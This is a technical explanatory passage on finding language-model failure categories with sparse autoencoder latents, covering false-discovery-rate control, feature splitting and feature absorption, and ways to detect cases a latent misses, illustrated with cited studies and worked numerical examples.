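The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false positive. Analysts who can tolerate a few may prefer to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the latents they accept. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest, finding the largest rank r at which the p-value is at most r × q / M, and accepting the latents with the r smallest p-values. Here q is the tolerated share and M is the number of tests.

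The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is usually more lenient than Bonferroni, but the eight fragments would still not be significant. With M = 1,024 and q = 0.1, a p-value of 0.018 qualifies only if about 186 latents have p-values at least that small. Only about 26 do, counting both the fragments and the chance findings.

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) apply this procedure to latents associated with a language model's answers. They choose latents on 7,063 prompts and measure their effects on 1,755 others. A failure analysis also needs to choose and measure latents on separate prompts, because the latents that rank highest on one set do so partly by chance.

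Benjamini–Hochberg takes one p-value per latent. An alternative that considers all the latents together is the knockoff method, which Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied to sparse autoencoders. For each latent, the method generates an artificial copy, the knockoff, which has the same pattern of correlations with the other latents but is constructed without using the outcome. A regression with an L1 penalty then predicts the outcome from all the latents and all the knockoffs. Each latent gets a score:

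W = |coefficient of the latent| − |coefficient of its knockoff|

A latent unrelated to the outcome is as likely to score below zero as above it. The number of strongly negative scores therefore estimates how many strongly positive ones are false. The method accepts every latent with W ≥ t, where t is the smallest threshold that satisfies

(1 + number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (number of latents with W ≥ t) ≤ q

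Enkhbayar tested this on 4,096 sentences from movie reviews, using a dictionary for Pythia-70M, a small open language model. The outcome was whether each sentence was positive or negative. With q = 0.1, the method accepted 129 of 512 latents. Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% carry no relevant signal, but a test can also reject a latent because the evidence is too weak, as can easily happen when the latent captures only a fragment of a real cause.

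Several details make the method awkward for split causes. The dictionary had 32,768 latents, and Enkhbayar kept only the 512 with the highest average activation, because the method needs more examples than latents. A fragment that fires as strongly as the unsplit latent, but on an eighth of the prompts, has an eighth of its average activation, so it is much more likely to be dropped. Because of the "1 +" in the formula, the method must accept at least ten latents or none at q = 0.1, so it could not return just the eight fragments even if they were the only latents related to failure. Finally, the guarantee assumes that the knockoffs imitate the latents correctly, but Enkhbayar generates them from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, which is a poor match for latents that are zero on most inputs.

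Enkhbayar suggests testing groups of latents first and then individual latents within the groups that pass, but leaves this for future work. This approach would suit split causes well, since the eight fragments together have a z of 6.8, but the analyst would first have to know which latents belong in the group.

### Putting the fragments back together

An analyst can look for the group by comparing the latents' decoder directions. If eight latents in a wide dictionary all match the same latent in a narrow one under the similarity threshold that Leask and colleagues use, they are plausible fragments of it. The same rule can also produce false groups, because a combined latent, such as the one for Einstein, could link a group about Germany to a group about science. An analyst who followed every link would merge the two.

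Latents with similar directions do not necessarily fire on related prompts. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove that, even when the dictionaries reconstruct their inputs perfectly, two latents can have identical directions and never fire on the same input, or have perpendicular directions and always fire together in fixed proportion. This is possible because the encoder determines when a latent fires, while the decoder determines what it contributes. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports an average cosine similarity of only 0.57 between a latent's encoder and decoder vectors. The similarity tended to be lower for latents with close neighbours, whose encoders must distinguish between inputs that their decoders represent in much the same way.

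An analyst could also find duplicate failure categories by having a language model compare their labels, using the prompt with which Movva and colleagues compared their hypotheses to the known topics. Their model judged whether two descriptions were the same, related or distinct, and they scored each judgment 1, 0.5 or 0 and averaged five of these scores. BehaviorBox, a method for finding texts on which one language model does better than another, also groups its features.

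Categories with similar labels can contain different examples, as the results on Wikipedia articles show. The judge considered "hurricanes or tropical storms" to be the same as the reference topic of Atlantic tropical cyclones, yet the two sets of articles had an F1 score of only 0.52. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect match scores 1. The judge rated the overly narrow label about New York State highways as only "related" to its topic, but its F1 was higher, at 0.71. Before merging two categories, an analyst should therefore compare the prompts that fit each label as well as the wording.

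An analyst who already suspects a common cause can use k-sparse probing to test whether several latents share it. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues used this method in *A is for Absorption* (2024) to find latents that detect the first letter of a word. They trained an L1-penalized linear probe on all the latents, kept the k latents with the largest weights, and trained an ordinary probe on those alone. They repeated this for k from 1 to 15 and counted the feature as split if adding one more latent raised the probe's F1 score by more than 0.03.

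In a dictionary of about 16,000 latents for Gemma 2, F1 for the letter "L" rose clearly when k went from one latent to two. One latent fired on words starting with a lowercase "l" and the other on those starting with an uppercase "L". For the letter "N", F1 hardly changed as k increased. The researchers chose the threshold of 0.03 after looking at cases like these, in which real splits raised F1 by 0.05 to 0.10. They also found more splitting in dictionaries where fewer latents fired at once.

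Applied to the invented example, the test would work well. If each of the eight latents fires only on negated instructions, a probe with k of them has perfect precision and a recall of k/8, which gives

F1 = 2k / (8 + k)

F1 rises from 0.22 with one latent to 0.40 with two, and from 0.93 with seven to 1 with all eight. Every step exceeds 0.03, so the test would detect the full split. But it would miss very small fragments. If the other latents already cover the rest of the cause perfectly, the last one must cover about 6% of the prompts to be detected, or at least 24 of the 400 here.

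Labelling takes the most work. A program can easily check the first letter of a word, but a person or a language model must mark which prompts contain a negated instruction. The analyst cannot avoid this work by training the probe to predict failure itself, because a latent for a different cause would also improve that prediction. The test would then count two separate causes as one split feature.

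After finding a group of latents, the analyst can count a prompt as inside the merged category if any of them fires, and then recompute the separation score. The score must be recomputed on new prompts because unrelated latents can also form a high-scoring group by chance. Suppose nine unrelated latents each fire on a different set of 50 prompts, and each set happens to contain ten failures. Merged, they form a category of 450 prompts with 90 failures and a z of 7.2, which looks even stronger than the real cause. On new prompts, the failure rate of this accidental group would fall to about 10%, while the rate for negated instructions would stay near 20%.

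### Can co-firing reveal fragments that rarely fire together?

Counting how often two latents fire on the same prompt won't reveal that they are related if the split is clean, because they never fire together. In the example, each negated prompt activates exactly one of the eight latents.

The lack of overlap also does little to show whether two latents are related. Two unrelated latents that each fire on 50 of 10,000 prompts would share only 0.25 prompts on average, and about 78% of such pairs would share none. If each fired on 400 prompts, chance would predict 16 shared prompts, and finding none would be surprising. Splitting produces latents that fire on few prompts, so the comparison has little statistical power.

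Comparing the latents' effects on the model's output has the same weakness. Suvorikova and colleagues define a similarity measure that removes each latent's contribution and compares the resulting changes input by input. A latent has no effect on inputs where it does not fire, so two latents that split one failure cause but never fire together have a similarity of zero, even if removing either one would change the output in the same way.

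A second dictionary can supply the missing link. Suvorikova and colleagues model an idealised split in which one dictionary has a single latent and the other divides its inputs among several fragments with the same decoder direction. They measure how similarly two latents fire with

similarity = E[h₁h₂] / √(E[h₁²] × E[h₂²])

where h₁ and h₂ are the latents' activations. Any two fragments have a similarity of zero. The similarity between a fragment and the unsplit latent is the square root of the fragment's share of the total squared activation. For eight equal fragments this is √(1/8), or about 0.35. An unrelated latent firing on 50 random prompts would have a similarity of only about 0.01 with the unsplit latent in the example, if both are either on or off. Eight latents that never fire together but all have a similarity of 0.35 with the same latent elsewhere are therefore strong candidates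 for regrouping.

*MetaSAEs* (2026) uses the same idea to distinguish splitting from specialisation. A latent that has split should often fire together with several latents in the other dictionary, after adjusting for how often each one fires, whereas a latent that has only become narrower would not. This pattern appeared in case studies comparing an ordinary dictionary with one that a training penalty had made harder to decompose.

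The method depends on the other dictionary having a suitable broad latent, and a broad latent may combine unrelated subjects. For example, the mixed latent for mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films would also overlap with several narrower latents that rarely fire together, so regrouping around it would put all three subjects in one failure category. The analyst still has to read prompts from each fragment and check that they share something that could plausibly cause the failure.

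With a token-level dictionary, whether two latents fire together also depends on whether they are compared on single words or whole prompts. The latents for lowercase and uppercase "L" never fire on the same word, but both will fire somewhere in most long English prompts. Many unrelated latents will too, so two latents firing in the same prompts is weak evidence that one feature has been split between them.

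### When a split is worth keeping

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues do not treat splitting as a fault in itself, because the uppercase and lowercase latents are both easy to identify and either level of detail may be useful. A split helps a failure analysis when the model fails at different rates on the parts, as in the earlier example of restaurant reviews about low and high prices.

Suppose that four of the eight fragments forbid a format, such as a list, and the other four forbid a topic. If the model fails on 64 of the 200 format prompts and 16 of the 200 topic prompts, the combined failure rate is still 20%, but the separate rates are 32% and 8%. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (z = 6.0). The topic prompts fail slightly less often than the average prompt, so "negated instructions" would be a misleading description of the problem.

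Smaller differences between fragments are weak evidence that their failure rates really differ. If two fragments have 50 prompts each and the same true failure rate of 20%, their observed rates can differ by 16 percentage points by chance. Eight fragments form 28 pairs, so the most extreme pair will often differ by more than that. An analyst who compares fragments therefore needs to correct for multiple tests and check the result on new prompts, just as when comparing latents with the rest of the dataset.

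Fragments with equal failure rates may need different fixes. The model might fail to follow "do not use a list" because its training rewarded lists, and "never mention prices" because the instruction came too early in a long prompt. The separation score cannot distinguish between these causes.

When the dictionary comes from the model's own activations, one possible fix is to change the latent's activation inside the model. Guo and colleagues show that a latent's association with a behaviour poorly predicts the effect of such a change. In one example, Gemma 2 gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the latent most strongly associated with the behaviour barely changed this probability, while switching off the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Across four pairs of models and dictionaries, predictions based on association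 got the direction of the change right in only 17–35% of the cases where switching off a single latent had an effect. Predictions from the model's gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the activations, were right in 91–97%.

Two fragments of a failure category may have the same failure rate but respond differently to the same fix. The analyst can check by applying the fix and measuring the failure rate separately for each fragment. This also works for fixes that do not involve latents, such as rewording the prompts or adding training examples. If the fix reduces failures on "do not use a list" but not on "never mention prices", the two should remain separate categories even though their original failure rates were equal.

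## Why does a broad category skip cases it should contain?

In feature absorption, a broad latent remains but stops firing on some of the inputs it appears to describe. A more specific latent fires on those inputs instead and also represents the broad feature there. When a feature splits cleanly, by contrast, narrow latents replace the broad one and together still cover its cases. Analysts can easily overlook the cases missing because of absorption, since they usually judge a latent by the examples on which it fires.

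### How a child feature absorbs its parent

Absorption involves a parent feature and a child feature that occurs only when the parent does. For example, the word "short" always starts with S, so "short" is a child of "starts with S". Suppose both features have strength 1 and perpendicular directions, and the dictionary has a latent for each. Ideally, the parent latent would fire on every word starting with S, including "short", and the child latent would fire only on "short".

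This arrangement uses two latents for "short", although the parent latent adds little because the child feature already implies the parent feature. Training can remove the redundancy by turning the child latent's direction until it points halfway between the two features. The child latent then represents both features, and the parent latent no longer has to fire on "short".

| Input | Without absorption | With absorption |
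|---|---|---|
| Another word starting with S | parent fires at 1; L1 = 1 | parent fires at 1; L1 = 1 |
| "short" | parent and child each fire at 1; L1 = 2 | only the child fires, at 1.41; L1 = 1.41 |

Both versions reconstruct both inputs exactly. When every decoder direction has length 1, the drop from 2 to 1.41 is the same as for combined latents such as "blue square", but here the dictionary also keeps the parent latent for all the other words.

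The parent latent can skip "short" because its encoder can differ from its decoder. The encoder can subtract the child's strength from the parent's, which gives 1 − 0 = 1 for other words starting with S and 1 − 1 = 0 for "short". The decoder direction is still exactly "starts with S", so checking it would not reveal that the latent skips "short".

Chanin and colleagues, who named the effect in *A is for Absorption*, prove that absorption lowers the training loss. They describe its extent by a number δ between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). With f₁ as the parent's direction and f₂ as the child's, the two latents are:

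| Latent | Encoder | Decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | f₁ − δf₂ | f₁ |
| Child | f₂ | f₂ + δf₁ |

When an input contains both features, the parent latent fires at 1 − δ and the child latent at 1. The reconstruction is (1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂, which is exact whatever the value of δ. The average L1 from the two latents is

p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

where p₁₁ is the share of inputs with both features and p₁₀ is the share with the parent alone. Raising δ lowers this sum without any cost in reconstruction, so the loss is lowest when absorption is complete.

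In this proof the child's decoder direction gets longer as δ rises, so the L1 for a child case falls from 2 to 1. If the direction must keep a length of 1, the L1 is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which still falls as δ rises, from 2 to 1.41, so the conclusion holds. However, the proof covers only this one family of solutions and does not show that training will reach complete absorption. Dorrell's result on dogs and labradors is more general because it rules out such a parent and child pair in any optimal dictionary with an L1 penalty.

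*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "absorption" differently, to mean that a shared direction for "fruit" replaces separate latents for apples, bananas and pears. In a failure analysis, this would remove the narrow categories and leave the broad one intact, which is close to the opposite of the problem here.

### Does training actually find this solution?

Chanin and colleagues tested this by training a dictionary with four latents on artificial data with four perpendicular features. One feature occurred on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the features occurred independently, the dictionary learned one clean latent for each.

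The researchers then made one of the rarer features (the child) occur only with the common one (the parent), keeping the child's overall frequency at 5%. The parent latent now fired only when the child was absent, on 20% of inputs instead of 25%, so it missed a fifth of its cases. The child latent's direction had become a mixture of both features. The latents for the two independent features were as clean as before.

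The dictionary had a latent available for every feature, so the gap did not come from a shortage of latents, as hedging does.

In this experiment every feature had a strength of exactly 1. When the researchers let the parent's strength vary, the parent latent often fired weakly instead of not at all:

| Parent feature | Child feature | Parent latent | Child latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
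| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

The child latent contains the two features in a fixed ratio, so it cannot represent a change in the strength of only one of them. The parent latent fires just enough to make up the difference, which Chanin and colleagues call partial absorption.

Partial absorption also occurred when the child feature appeared without its parent 5% of the time. When both were present, the parent latent fired at 0.67 instead of 1.00. A strong tendency for two features to occur together can therefore be enough for absorption, even without a strict logical relationship such as the one between a word and its first letter.

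Absorption also occurs in dictionaries without an L1 penalty. The researchers found a clear pattern of it in a variant of TopK that limits the number of latents firing across a batch of inputs. Merging is rewarded in such a dictionary because it lets another latent fire within the limit.

In a TopK dictionary, a parent latent can also miss a case because other latents crowd it out. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, studied dictionaries for Gemma 2 and found that the parent latent usually had a positive value on the cases it missed, but other latents had larger values and filled all k places. A weak leftover value, such as the 0.22 in the table, would be easy to crowd out, so partial absorption could become a complete miss.

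### The case of "short" in Gemma 2

Chanin and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Gemma Scope, a public collection of dictionaries that Google DeepMind trained on Gemma 2. Each prompt listed several words with their first letters, then gave one more word and left the model to supply its first letter. They examined the activations at that last word.

One dictionary, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, has a latent that looks like a detector for words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81 on that task. It fires on most of these words but not on "short", even though a linear probe can recover the first letter from the activations and the model can spell the word. Instead, a different latent fires that responds to variants of "short", including the word in capitals.

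This "short" latent's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fires about five times as strongly as the main latent, so it contributes a similar amount of that direction.

The researchers switched off the latents one at a time to find out which one the model depended on. Each time, they measured how far the model's score for the correct letter fell relative to the average score for the other letters. Switching off the "short" latent had an effect of more than 6, while switching off any other latent had an effect well below 0.5.

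This result could also arise because the model needs the word's identity to spell it. Chanin and colleagues therefore removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction and repeated the test. The latent no longer had a significant effect, so the model had been using that component to identify the first letter.

### Counting absorbed cases

Chanin and colleagues turned this case study into a measure, the absorption rate. For each letter, they use k-sparse probing to find the main latent, or several main latents if the feature has split. They then collect the tokens that a linear probe correctly assigns to the letter but on which none of the main latents fires. Not all of these misses are absorption, so they estimate how much each firing latent contributes to the model's answer. They count a token as absorbed if the most important latent meets two conditions:

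- its direction has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe's direction;
- its effect is at least 1.0 larger than that of the next latent.

The rate is

absorption rate = absorbed tokens / tokens the probe correctly assigns to the letter

The researchers chose both thresholds by inspecting cases, and they report that a wide range of values would work about as well. They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones and some they trained on small Llama and Qwen models. The absorption rate was higher in wider dictionaries and in those with a lower L0, but it varied widely between letters.

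Both trends fit the mechanism. A word can absorb its first letter only if it has its own latent, and a wider dictionary has room for more such latents. At a lower L0, fewer latents fire at once, so the word's latent is more likely to fire in place of the first-letter latent. A sparser dictionary can therefore contain broad latents that are usually correct when they fire but miss many cases.

The measured absorption rate is probably too low, as Chanin and colleagues acknowledge. It counts a case only when every main latent is inactive, so it leaves out partial absorption. It also misses cases in which several latents absorb the feature together. The measure stops working after layer 17 of the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. By then the model has copied the word's first letter to the position where it will write its answer, so switching off latents at the original word has little effect.

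### How SAEBench counts partial absorption

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for comparing sparse autoencoders, revises the measure to cover these cases. The revised version measures how much each latent contributes along the probe's direction instead of how much it affects the model's answer, and it works at any layer.

For each token that the probe classifies correctly, let B be the total contribution of the main latents and A the total contribution of the absorbing latents. If B is smaller than the amount of the probe's direction in the original activation, the token's score is

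absorption score = A / (A + B)

If the main latents account for the whole amount, the score is zero. A dictionary's score is the average over all correctly classified tokens.

In the artificial data, when both features had strength 1, the parent latent fired at 0.22 and the child latent supplied roughly the remaining 0.78 of the parent feature. The revised score for this input is about 0.78 / (0.78 + 0.22) = 0.78. The original rate would count no absorption here, because the parent latent fired.

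The revised measure may overcount absorption. A latent must make a positive contribution to count as absorbing, but the benchmark's published settings set no minimum for that contribution or for the latent's similarity to the probe, and they allow any number of absorbing latents. Small overlaps with unrelated latents can therefore raise the score whenever the main latents fall slightly short.

Karvonen and colleagues applied the measure to dictionaries with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. Absorption worsened with width in every design they tested, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs. It was lower at higher L0. These comparisons come mainly from Gemma 2. In a much smaller model, Pythia-160M, the results on absorption and several other tests showed substantially different patterns. The researchers suggest that small models represent properties such as spelling less reliably.

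Published absorption figures are often not comparable. Karvonen and colleagues plot one minus the score, so a higher value means less absorption. *AdaptiveK* (2025) reports both the average absorbed fraction and the share of cases with full absorption. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) counts at most three absorbing latents per token, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.1 with the probe. It also extends the test from first letters to families of concepts.

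### Where do the missing cases go?

In the example of "short", the absorbing latent fires on a small group of words that all belong to the parent. Zhang, Lin and colleagues found that this is unusual when they compared the tokens on which latents fire in 36 of the SAEBench dictionaries for Gemma 2. In 99.99% of cases, the absorbing latent and the parent latent each fired on some tokens that the other did not. About half of the absorbing latent's tokens did not start with the parent's letter.

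In one TopK dictionary with about 4,000 latents, the main latent for tokens starting with S missed 682 of them. One latent for the fragment "st" fired on 306 of those, but it also fired on tokens such as "estanding", where the fragment isn't at the start. In other cases, many of the absorbing latents represented single words or stems. Each accounted for about 1% of the main latent's misses, and together they accounted for 50–71%.

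As L0 increased and sparsity fell, the parent latent became more likely to fire when the child latent fired, with the probability rising from 0.41 to 0.91 and then to 0.99. The parent latent recovered its missing cases, but the researchers describe the result at the highest L0 values as polysemanticity, in which one latent covers several unrelated concepts.

They also found that a latent's total number of misses correlated only weakly with absorption (0.15). The correlation rose to 0.95 when they counted only missed cases that another latent had taken over. Low recall alone is therefore weak evidence of absorption, because the latent may represent a slightly different concept, or the dictionary may not represent those cases well anywhere.

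### What absorption does to a failure rate

Splitting a failure cause into equal fragments weakens the evidence but leaves the failure rate almost unchanged. Absorption can change the rate itself. If a share s of a category's prompts is absorbed and those prompts fail at a rate r, the rate among the rest is

remaining rate = (original rate − s × r) / (1 − s)

In the invented example, the model fails on 80 of 400 prompts with a negated instruction. Suppose that a latent for "do not use a list" absorbs 100 of these prompts, and that the model fails on 35% of those and on 15% of the other 300. The broad latent now fires only on the 300 prompts, which include 45 failures. The other 35 failures are counted outside the category, and the failure rate there rises from 0.096 to 955/9,700 = 0.098. The separation score falls from 0.104 to 0.052.

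The effect depends on how often the model fails on the absorbed prompts:

| Failure rate of the 100 absorbed prompts | Failure rate of the 300 that remain | Separation score | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| No absorption (all 400 remain) | 20% | 0.104 | 6.8 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.103 | 5.9 |
| 35% | 15% | 0.052 | 2.9 |
| 5% | 25% | 0.155 | 8.8 |

If absorption is unrelated to failure, the category keeps its failure rate but loses a quarter of its prompts and 20 of its 80 failures. An analyst would then describe the problem correctly but underestimate its size. If the model fails less often on the absorbed prompts than on the others, the remaining category has a higher failure rate than the full one.

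There is little reason to expect the absorbed prompts to be typical of the broad category. Training does not use information about failures, but the prompts it removes from the category share a specific property, here a ban on lists, and the model may handle list bans better or worse than other negated instructions.

If the model fails on 35% of the absorbed prompts, the broad category has a p-value of 0.0034, which is above the limit of 0.0025 for 20 hypotheses. If the child latent fires on exactly the 100 absorbed prompts, its separation score is 0.253 and its z is 8.4. The analyst would report a problem with instructions that ban lists and reject the broader category of negated instructions. Yet the model also fails on 15% of the other prompts with negated instructions, compared with 9.6% of prompts without them.

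The absorbed prompts distort this comparison by lowering the rate inside the category and raising the rate outside it. Comparing the 300 remaining prompts only with prompts that contain no negated instruction gives a passing result (z = 3.1, p = 0.0018). However, the analyst has to know which prompts were absorbed to make that comparison.

The child category may also be less clear than this example suggests. If its latent fires on lists in general, the category might include another 100 list requests that fail at about the usual rate. Its failure rate would then be about 22%, and its label might not mention negation.

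As with splitting, a broad label would let annotation recover all 400 prompts, but the analyst has to select the latent before labelling it. After absorption, the broad latent's correlation with failure is 0.029, below the 0.042 of the small latent that fires on ten prompts, five of them failures. An analyst who ranks latents by correlation may therefore never label the broad one.

Partial absorption could also affect the label. If partly absorbed prompts about lists end up among the weakly firing examples in the HypotheSAEs procedure, the labelling model may write a label that excludes them, such as "forbids mentioning a topic". Annotation based on that label would then leave them out too. This is an inference from the procedure, and neither Movva and colleagues nor the absorption studies tested it.

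### Evidence from tokens and from whole texts

The measured absorption rates all come from token activations, and most concern first letters. Spelling is convenient to study because a program can check every answer, but it is very different from a property such as a negated instruction. None of these studies measured absorption in failure categories.

The share of missing prompts can also differ from the token-level rate. If the broad latent misses 25% of relevant tokens and the misses are independent, a prompt with three relevant tokens drops out only 1.6% of the time under the any-token rule. The misses may not be independent, though, because a single child feature could affect all three tokens.

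An embedding gives each text only one vector, so the broad latent has no other token on which to fire. Absorption requires a sparse dictionary and features that tend to occur together, but it does not depend on tokens. Whole texts contain many such features, for example a sport and a particular team. It is therefore reasonable to expect absorption in dictionaries trained on embeddings, but none of the studies described here reports an absorption rate for them.

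The closest evidence comes from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg's embedding dictionaries, where the broad "a" latent lost most of its "ab" cases at a width of 2,048. This looks like absorption, but the published figures measure recall, not how much of the "a" feature the other latents carried. Zhang, Lin and colleagues also trained dictionaries on embeddings of sentences from restaurant and business reviews, and measured how well latents matched the star ratings. No star rating is a broader category that includes another, so those results provide little evidence about absorption.

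Requiring a sparse autoencoder's encoder and decoder to use the same directions might change the risk that a broad category skips cases it should contain. *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a TopK dictionary for embeddings with this constraint, which rules out the solution in the proof by Chanin and colleagues, where the parent latent's encoder and decoder differ.

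Absorption is still possible in such a dictionary if the sparsity constraint is tight enough. Suppose k = 1 and the child latent points halfway between the two features. When both features are present, the child latent has a value of 1.41 and the parent latent 1, so only the child latent fires. When the parent feature occurs alone, the child latent has a value of 0.71 and the parent latent 1, so only the parent latent fires. Both reconstructions are exact, but the parent latent again misses every case that contains the child feature.

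## How can an analyst find the cases a category has missed?

An analyst who reads the prompts on which a latent fires can find cases that don't belong in a category, but not cases that the category has missed. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a latent in a dictionary for Gemma 2 that fired on mentions of living rooms. It picked out English sentences containing the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random text with the property above a random text without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64. The latent did not fire on the French phrase at all, which someone reading only English examples would have had no reason to suspect.

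To find missed cases, an analyst needs to judge membership in the category without relying on the latent. A language model can check whether other prompts fit the category's label, or write new prompts that should make the latent fire. A linear probe can also detect the labelled concept.

### Annotating prompts outside the category

The simplest check is to have a language model mark which prompts fit the label and compare its marks with where the latent fires. The sample has to include prompts on which the latent doesn't fire. In the invented example of absorption, the latent fires on 300 of the 400 prompts with a negated instruction. The 100 missed prompts are among the 9,700 on which it doesn't fire, so a random sample of 500 from those 9,700 would contain only about five. Finding exactly five would give an estimated recall of 76%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 57%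 to 90%.

Annotation errors also matter more when misses are rare. If the language model wrongly marks 1% of the 9,600 prompts without a negated instruction as having one, it adds 96 false members, almost as many as the 100 real misses. The latent's recall would then appear to be 60% instead of 75%. A person should therefore read the apparent misses before concluding that the latent missed them.

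An analyst can search faster by looking only at failed prompts. If the model fails on 35% of the absorbed prompts, then 35 of the 955 failures outside the category belong in it. That is 3.7%, compared with 1% of all silent prompts. But the analyst must also annotate successful prompts before recalculating the failure rate, because otherwise every recovered case would be a failure.

### Using a linear probe as a second detector

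A linear probe can narrow the search further. The analyst labels a random sample of prompts, trains the probe on the same vectors the dictionary uses, and reads the prompts that the probe flags but that don't activate the latent. Chanin and colleagues used a similar method to find the words their first-letter latents missed. Suppose the probe flags 95% of prompts with a negated instruction and 1% of the others. It would flag 95 of the 100 missed prompts and 96 others, so the analyst would read 191 prompts instead of 9,700.

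The probe needs training labels that don't come from the latent. If the analyst treated every prompt that doesn't activate the latent as a negative example, the instructions that ban lists would all count as negatives, and the probe would learn to miss them too. Random sampling avoids this but yields few examples. Out of 1,000 random prompts, about 40 would contain a negated instruction, and only about ten of those would ban lists.

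The probe can also help locate the fault. If it detects the missed prompts, the vectors contain the information but the dictionary's broad latent does not capture it. If the probe misses them too, the vectors may not represent the property in a form a linear method can detect, and a different dictionary may not help. A language model that reads the text directly could still find those cases.

Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes with latents on the 113 classification tasks mentioned earlier, and their results are part of the evidence that probes detect known concepts better. One task was to decide whether a name belongs to a basketball player. The comparison used Gemma 2's activations at the last token of each prompt. For each task, the researchers chose the 16 or 128 latents whose average activations differed most between the two classes, then trained a logistic regression on them.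 They compared this with five standard classifiers, including logistic regression, trained directly on Gemma 2's activations.

When many methods are compared, one may win on the test data by luck. The researchers therefore simulated an analyst who picks the method that does best on separate validation data. When the options included latents, this analyst chose them for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUC fell slightly. Latents also did not improve average performance when training examples were scarce, when one class was rare, or when some training labels were wrong.

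These tests used only the last token, whereas many failure studies pool activations over a whole prompt. Taking each latent's maximum over all tokens increased the share of tasks on which latents beat the usual classifiers from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the share dropped to 8.7% when the researchers also compared the latents with a probe that could combine information from all tokens. Even this comparison probably overstates how well latents work as failure categories, because most categories depend on a single latent, while the tests used 16 or 128.

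In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) used latents to detect text written by AI. On one test set that differed from the training data, their classifier had an AUC of 0.942, compared with 0.856 for a version of Gemma 2 that they had fine-tuned for the same task. The fine-tuned model did better on data like its training set (0.998 against 0.971), so it may simply have generalised poorly. This result does not overturn the earlier finding, which compared latents with a linear probe on the same activations.

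A probe can also be less accurate than a latent when the probe's training labels contain errors. Kantamneni and colleagues studied a latent that seemed to fire on ungrammatical sentences in CoLA, a dataset labelled for grammaticality. Many of the sentences on which the latent differed from the label did look ungrammatical. In a sample of 1,000 sentences, a majority vote of three language models differed from the original label 25% of the time. On those sentences, the latent matched the vote considerably more often than a probe trained on the original labels. The probe had learned some of the dataset's errors, and a probe for a failure category could likewise learn an annotator's errors.

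### Testing the latent on new texts

Both of these checks begin with a label, so an inaccurate label can make a reliable latent look unreliable. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoid labels altogether. They define a latent's sensitivity as the probability that it fires on texts similar to those on which it already fires, and they measure it in three steps:

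1. They collect 15 short excerpts on which the latent fires. Ten have the strongest activations, and the other five come from a random draw that favours stronger activations.
2. They show the excerpts to a language model and ask for ten new texts with the same property.
3. They run the new texts through the original model and its dictionary, and count the share on which the latent fires.

In early trials, adding an automatically written label to the request made the latent less likely to fire on the new texts. The researchers think this happened because some labels were too general or imprecise.

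In a test of 2,061 latents from a Gemma Scope dictionary with about a million latents, most scored well. But some latents with good descriptions had low sensitivity. Of the 1,347 latents with an automatic interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on no more than half of their new texts, and 23 fired on no more than a fifth. With only ten texts per latent, chance may explain some of the 82. A latent that fires on 80% of similar texts would fire on five or fewer out of ten about 3% of the time, if the texts are independent. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the 23.

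Another possible explanation is that the new texts lacked the required property. To check this, raters compared texts with a latent's real examples without knowing where each text came from. Of the 62 generated texts that had failed to fire the latent, they rated 79% as indistinguishable from the real examples and only one as unrelated. They rated 83% of the texts that had fired the latent as indistinguishable. The sample was small, and one of the researchers helped with the ratings, but the result suggests that most of these misses were genuine.

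Sensitivity fell as dictionaries became wider. It averaged 0.92 to 0.94 in Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 65,000 latents, and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with about a million. The share of similar texts that an average latent missed roughly doubled, from 6–8% to 13–15%. Sensitivity also declined with width in all seven SAEBench designs that Tian and colleagues tested, including Matryoshka SAEs. At a given width, sensitivity was higher when more latents fired at once. Absorption likewise gets worse with width and eases when more latents fire, but sensitivity measures missed cases whatever their cause.

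These averages exclude 51% of latents at the smaller width and 79% at the larger one. The researchers left out any latent for which they found fewer than 15 examples in two million tokens, and any that stopped firing on more than a tenth of its examples once the examples were shortened. The results therefore describe fairly common latents that do not need much context, while a failure category may be rare or depend on a long prompt.

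A high score does not rule out absorption either. If the latent for negated instructions never fires on prompts that ban lists, none of the 15 examples will ban a list, and the language model may not write any new prompts that do. The latent could then fire on all ten new texts and still miss a quarter of the category. This is an inference from the design of the test. To find such gaps, the analyst can ask for variations that the examples lack, such as other kinds of prohibition, longer prompts or other languages. Kantamneni and colleagues did something similar when they translated "living room" into 15 languages.

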